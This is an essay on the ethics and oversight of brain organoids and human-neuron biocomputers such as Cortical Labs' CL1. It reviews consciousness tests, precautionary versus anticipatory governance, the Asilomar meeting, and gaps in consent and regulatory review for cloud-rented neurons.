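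Looking specifically for pleasure and pain is no easier. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, a 2019 paper by Koplin and Savulescu, points out that the brain has no pain receptors, so an organoid might be unable to feel pain, though it might suffer in other ways, such as from sensory deprivation. Finding tissue from a brain region involved in pleasure and displeasure wouldn't establish much either. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* describes such processing as spread across the whole adult brain, and organoids differ in size and structure from batch to batch.

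### The tests that Razi reviewed

*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, a 2024 review by Bayne, Seth and colleagues, says that no tests yet exist for many of the groups that most need them. Razi co-wrote it, as twelfth of 13 authors. The review places organoids, AI systems and xenobots (tiny synthetic organisms made from animal cells) clearly further from the agreed cases of consciousness than infants, unresponsive patients or closely related animals, but it doesn't say whether organoids are conscious. It doesn't list flat cultures like DishBrain, though the same difficulties apply to them.

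Their main concern is validating tests for consciousness, because a test can produce few false alarms in one population and many in another. An unresponsive patient who imagines playing tennis when asked to provides strong evidence of consciousness, but an AI system that follows an instruction provides much weaker evidence. Appealing to a theory of consciousness doesn't solve this, because scientists take at least 22 seriously and most are about adult humans.

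Bayne and colleagues propose starting with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and seeing which tests for consciousness agree. Researchers would then try those tests on neighbouring groups, such as people who are asleep or sedated, and trust each test more or less according to how well it matched the others. After several rounds, they would move on to stranger cases. The approach is modelled on the history of the thermometer, which people first judged by whether it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later came to trust over that sense. A test wouldn't need full validation in humans and animals before researchers tried it on an organoid, but humans would keep a certain priority.

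This is the most careful of the proposals, but it is slow and could miss an experience very unlike a human one. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that risk. If consciousness has a different physical basis in organoids, tests refined on people might never detect it. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch replied with a different view of where to look.

### Starting with the simplest systems

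*Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in April 2024, proposed testing possible signs of consciousness first in cultures and then in gradually more complex systems. Its four authors include Savulescu but not Razi, and two of them, Kagan and Alon Loeffler, work for Cortical Labs.

Their reason is that human brains run many processes at once. When a volunteer reports seeing a red dot, the scanner picks up attention, memory and speech along with whatever produces the experience. A culture has far fewer processes to separate. If a supposed sign of consciousness appears even in a culture, that sign probably doesn't require a complex brain.

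Kagan and colleagues give the example of neural criticality, a pattern of activity balanced between order and disorder, which other researchers had proposed as an index of consciousness in patients. An earlier study that Kagan co-wrote found near-critical activity in flat cultures, especially when they were receiving structured information from a game. Kagan and colleagues conclude that criticality alone can't serve as a marker of consciousness.

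That conclusion is probably right, but it assumes that the cultures aren't conscious. Someone who thought they might be conscious could take the same result as weak evidence that they are. Human reports complicate an experiment, but they also give researchers something to check a test against, and cultures can't give reports. So work on simple systems can show which signs are easy to produce, but not which of them track experience. It needs to be combined with the human research that Bayne and colleagues describe, and Kagan and colleagues call for coordinated studies at every level, from single cells to whole organisms.

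Adding complexity until signs of consciousness appear also raises an ethical objection, because researchers may discover the threshold only after they have crossed it. Kagan and colleagues say that such signs would call for more rigorous ethical consideration, but by then the first system to suffer might already exist. Starting with very simple cultures keeps that risk low at first but does less to limit it later.

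### Limits now or limits later

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious possible harm can justify protective limits before anyone has proved it. Milford and colleagues apply it to DishBrain's successors. They think a moratorium on all related research may go too far, but they want restrictions on the number and type of neurons, on what the experiments are for and on how long they last. These would stay until there is some consensus on what consciousness is, how to measure it and how much suffering people are willing to accept. (They allow that the last answer might not be zero, since society accepts some suffering in animal research.)

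Kagan and colleagues think such measures would probably obstruct useful work. They prefer anticipatory governance because nobody can yet reliably predict the risks and benefits, and specialists don't agree on what kind of thing the technology is. Rules written now could restrict the wrong systems.

A laboratory that wanted to go from a million neurons to a hundred million would probably have to wait under the restrictions that Milford and colleagues want. Under anticipatory governance, it could go ahead with monitoring and public discussion, and change course if something worrying turned up.

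The lack of measures is a problem for each approach. With 22 theories of consciousness under consideration, waiting for a consensus could mean waiting indefinitely, and researchers would keep using mice in experiments where cultures might have replaced them. But monitoring is of little use if nobody has decided which results would be worrying, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to decide that none would be.

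For flat cultures, the anticipatory approach looks better. The case that they suffer depends on a theory whose authors tie feeling to bodies and brainstems. *Dimensions of consciousness and the moral status of brain organoids*, by N. Lipshitz and Boyd, another author of the 2024 proposal, argues that it is too soon to attribute moral status even to organoids. For more elaborate systems, the precautionary side is stronger on timing. Researchers could name in advance the features that would make them pause, such as brainstem-like tissue or internal needs that the system has to regulate, without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. Koplin and Savulescu took a compatible position in 2019, arguing for restrictions on organoid research once organoids become conscious. Such a limit is useful only if someone chooses the warning signs before anyone builds a system that might show them.

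## Oversight before innovation

The clearest view on oversight that is Razi's alone comes from a panel discussion for Melbourne's consular corps, where he appeared with a drug researcher and a computing researcher. According to Monash Lens' *From AI to living computers*, an article about the event, he pointed out that "ethical oversight must precede innovation" if people are to benefit from biocomputers responsibly. The wording is the article's paraphrase, so it's hard to tell how strongly he put it. (The article calls him a professor, which dates it to some time after the 2023 grant described below, when he was still an associate professor.)

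The sentence leaves open who would oversee the work, what would trigger a review and whether the reviewers could refuse anything. "Before" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it would have ruled out much of Razi's work since 2019, because no oversight system for this kind of computing existed. More loosely, it could mean that oversight must be in place before the technology becomes powerful. This reading better fits the article, according to which biocomputers are in their infancy and there is still time to prepare. But someone would then have to decide when the technology counts as powerful.

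Even on the looser reading, Razi's call sounds stricter than anticipatory governance, in which oversight develops along with the technology. Kagan and others proposed that approach without Razi. According to UC Santa Cruz, people at a meeting on organoids and AI also wanted guardrails "developed alongside the science", which is easier to achieve than having them ready beforehand.

### The 2040 roadmap

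In 2023 Razi won almost A$600,000 from Australia's National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants Program for a project with Cortical Labs. The project would study how neural cultures learn new tasks without losing old ones, which artificial neural networks do badly. In Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding*, Razi said the grant would help scale up the technology until it became "a viable replacement for in silico computing", meaning computing on silicon chips. He also said the research would give Australia "a significant strategic advantage".

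Monash released another version of the announcement, titled *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding*. Neither version mentions ethics or oversight. Funding announcements often omit both, so this is weak evidence about Razi's priorities. Still, a country that wants a strategic advantage has a reason to hurry, and waiting for a review body would slow it down.

Razi didn't expect the technology soon. In February 2023 he told Do that a computing platform powered by brain cells was "truly futuristic sci-fi stuff" and that the roadmap was 2040.

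Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in 2025. By April 2026, with help from an Australian government commercialisation grant, it had also opened its cloud service to users worldwide, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026). In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported that the company was working on two small data centres. The Melbourne one houses 120 CL1s, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. The company planned about 1,000 for Singapore and hoped that site would "start to take shape" around September 2026.

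Singapore has started much smaller, with a prototype of 20 CL1s. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, announced it in August after showing it to about 80 guests. Hon Weng Chong, who runs Cortical Labs, said at the event that the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application". In November, Edwards (2026) reported in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that Cortical Labs had linked 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem.

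None of this shows that Razi's forecast was wrong. Bloomberg put the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing, so 2040 may be about right, or too early, for a machine that competes with silicon. But oversight is needed now, because customers can already buy or rent living human neurons, and whether the donors agreed to this use has little to do with how well the neurons compute.

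Razi may have had little say in the CL1's launch, so it would be unfair to treat it as him breaking his own rule. Kagan told New Atlas that the company had developed DishBrain "pretty much in-house", with a few collaborators working on "some of the stuff around the edges". Kagan has a reason to stress the company's part, but Razi appears to be a collaborator, not an executive. The competing-interest statement in the 2024 nomenclature paper lists no tie between him and Cortical Labs. He still has an ordinary academic interest in the technology's success, since he has led a large grant and co-written papers on it.

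### The meeting at Asilomar

The founders of brain organoid research have their own worries about biocomputing. In November 2025 about 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA 50 years earlier. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who pioneered organoids, organised the meeting with Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor. The attendee list doesn't include Razi or anyone from Cortical Labs.

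Some of the pioneers feared that inflated claims about biocomputing would cause a backlash against the whole field, as STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025) reported. A few days before the meeting, Pașca had told Zimmer (2025) of The New York Times that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". This continued the 2023 dispute over overselling, but the critics now also had medical research to protect. Pașca uses organoids to study severe forms of autism, and he was preparing to test a resulting drug in patients. If a company's slogans led to a broad ban, those patients could be denied a treatment.

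Pașca was talking about companies that build computers around organoids, and his example was an American start-up, not Cortical Labs. But "actual intelligence" is a slogan on the Cortical Labs homepage, and most of the public won't distinguish between a flat culture and an organoid. NUS Medicine doesn't either in its announcement of the CL1 rack, which refers to "brain-like organoids".

The bioethicist Insoo Hyun told Zimmer that large arrays of organoids built for computers might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain, and that "if anything is going to support consciousness, it's going to be something like that". He thinks today's systems are too simple to suffer. He would worry more about a system with both memory and continuity of experience, because it might remember pain signals and dread their return.

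Hyun and Pașca could both be right. A company can exaggerate what its cells do now and still be building a system that will need oversight later. Pașca's complaint is a reason to describe the cells more modestly, but it does little to answer Hyun.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's report on the meeting, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), recommends continuous monitoring and practical guidance. (An assembloid is several organoids joined together.) Participants were wary of prohibitions. According to Collins, in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, they broadly felt that setting "bright lines" now could deprive patients of treatments. The patient advocates at the meeting wanted strong oversight but didn't want research to slow down.

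That argument for flexibility is much weaker for computing. A family waiting for a treatment has a more urgent claim than a company looking for a cheaper way to detect fraud. Some participants doubted that biocomputing meets any compelling need, and Chong's remarks partly support this doubt. He lists drug discovery, humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection as possible areas, but says the aim is still "to uncover the use cases" where neurons have an advantage.

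The main public benefit offered in Singapore is lower energy use, but there is little evidence for it. Stan (2026) notes in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the announcement contained no energy figures. Cortical Labs says elsewhere that a CL1 draws about 25 watts, so the 20 units would need about 500 watts, far less than a rack of AI chips. That saves energy only if the neurons do comparable work, which nobody has shown. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who attended Asilomar, told Zimmer that the attempt to match silicon AI with organoids is "fundamentally misguided".

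### Consciousness or more immediate problems?

Some ethicists think discussion of consciousness distracts from existing problems. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrating neural organoids and AI* that speculation about conscious organoids often overshadows the research's real benefits, risks and governance. They would first examine what happens when AI models help plan organoid experiments, analyse the results or control the stimulation, and how these systems might affect doctors' decisions.

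Conventional software may have made most of the decisions in the Doom demonstration. That does little harm in a video game, but if a drug company tested a compound on a similar system, the software could mask the fact that the cells had stopped responding normally. The company could then take a harmful drug into trials and hurt patients, whether or not the culture itself can suffer.

Harris and colleagues are right to put oversight first, at least for flat cultures. Reviewers can check whether the cells or the software produced the result of an experiment without a theory of consciousness, but someone still has to choose the warning signs of consciousness in advance.

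*Neural organoids*, a paper on how to handle possible sentience, argues that restrictions are justified only once there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a given type of organoid can have good or bad experiences, and that current organoids don't meet this standard. This is compatible with the Asilomar proposals, since monitoring isn't a restriction. It also makes monitoring more important, because without it nobody would know when the likelihood had become non-trivial.

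### Which rules would cover a rented CL1?

A start-up with no laboratory and no plans to publish could rent time on a CL1 over the internet to try out fraud detection. Cortical Labs advertises its cloud to customers like this as a way to work with neurons "without the need for a specialized lab".

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), a British report that mentions the CL1 by name, is the most detailed guide to the rules. The table draws on it for UK law and on the Asilomar report for American committees and international guidelines.

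| Existing rule | What it covers | Would it cover the start-up's use? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Human Tissue Act | Consent to store and use donated cells | No, it stops before the cell line |
| UK Stem Cell Bank's code | Embryonic stem cell lines | No, if the neurons come from reprogrammed adult or newborn cells |
| International stem cell guidelines | Stem cell research, including organoids | At most, they ask for a report |
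| US review boards for human research | People who take part in studies | No, a culture isn't a participant |
| UK animal research law | Living vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | No, unless someone puts the cells into an animal |

Cortical Labs' racks are in Melbourne and Singapore, so they would fall under the laws of Australia and Singapore, which may differ. The customer could be in a third country, which makes it unclear whose committee should review the project.

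**Donor consent** comes closest to covering the start-up, but donors give it too early. They usually consent broadly to future research, and a cell line can last indefinitely. Someone who donated skin for medical research might object to a company renting out neurons made from it. The human stem cells in the Pong experiment came from newborns, so their parents or guardians would have had to decide for them. Withdrawing consent may also be impossible in practice once a laboratory has made a cell line.

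The Asilomar participants singled out biocomputing as a use that donors might not have imagined. They didn't agree on a solution, because a consent form that lists every possible use would be unworkable and a vague one would leave donors poorly informed. The Nuffield Council proposes that forms mention any organoid uses that people can realistically foresee. By that standard, forms should mention computing, since companies now sell computers with human neurons in them.

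**Stem cell review** depends heavily on institutions. The International Society for Stem Cell Research asks laboratories only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are. University committees, funders and journals put its guidelines into practice. The start-up has no university committee, wants no grant and won't submit a paper, so nobody is in a position to ask it for even a report. In Singapore, the university grows the cells, so its committees could presumably review that part of the work. They wouldn't necessarily see what a remote customer does.

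Animal research review doesn't apply to neural organoids. "If they were animals, we've got the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee," Greely says in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, "but they're neither" human nor animal. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, he compares a mouse brain with an assembloid of 20 organoids, which could be about the same size. The law lets researchers cause mice pain but regulates how they do it, while nobody regulates the assembloid.

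The Nuffield Council on Bioethics knows about this gap but still thinks new legislation would be premature, because current organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a flat culture, but it covers only the cells' welfare. It doesn't address donors' objections to the use, or the lack of information about how many people are renting neurons and what for. The Council notes that another company, FinalSpark, rents out organoids for about US$1,000 a month without requiring customers to disclose their intended use.

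### Who could say no?

The Asilomar and Nuffield proposals provide some of the detail missing from Razi's sentence. Asilomar's working groups wanted an international body to advise local committees but didn't decide whether it should be new or part of an existing organisation. The Nuffield Council wants British regulators, funders, tissue banks and journals to write guidance together, and universities and companies to log their organoid projects for a central record.

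Asilomar participants suggested deciding in advance what combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review mandatory. The Nuffield Council similarly wants a list of features and experimental steps that may indicate sentience. Such a list will be hard to write, as HIVE's 15 linked cultures show. If they count as 15 small systems, they might never reach a size limit, while one system 15 times as large might. Counting them together only makes sense if the links let them work as a unit, so the rule would have to be based on how strongly the cultures influence one another as well as the number of cells.

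Neither proposal gives anyone much power to refuse. The Asilomar groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation and hoped journals, funders and professional societies would encourage people to follow it. Those incentives work on academics like Razi, who need grants and publications, but not on the imaginary start-up. The Nuffield Council comes closer to proposing a veto, saying tissue banks should withhold British tissue from overseas projects that would break UK law or ethical standards. That would have little effect on a CL1 at present, because UK law doesn't prohibit this use and the cells may come from elsewhere.

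The company that hosts the neurons is the obvious place to put a check. Cortical Labs could ask cloud customers what they plan to do, publish a summary, and send unusual requests to a committee with the power to turn them down. The committee would have to be independent, because a company that earns money from each customer shouldn't be the only one deciding which customers to refuse. A government could make these steps a condition of grants, and the Australian government has already funded both Razi's research and the company's commercialisation. This oversight would cost little while there are a few hundred machines, and wouldn't require anyone to settle what consciousness is.

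The international plan will take longer. According to the Asilomar report, a first draft of guidelines will take two to three years, which means 2028 at the earliest. Chong says the Singapore prototype is "the model we intend to replicate and scale globally".
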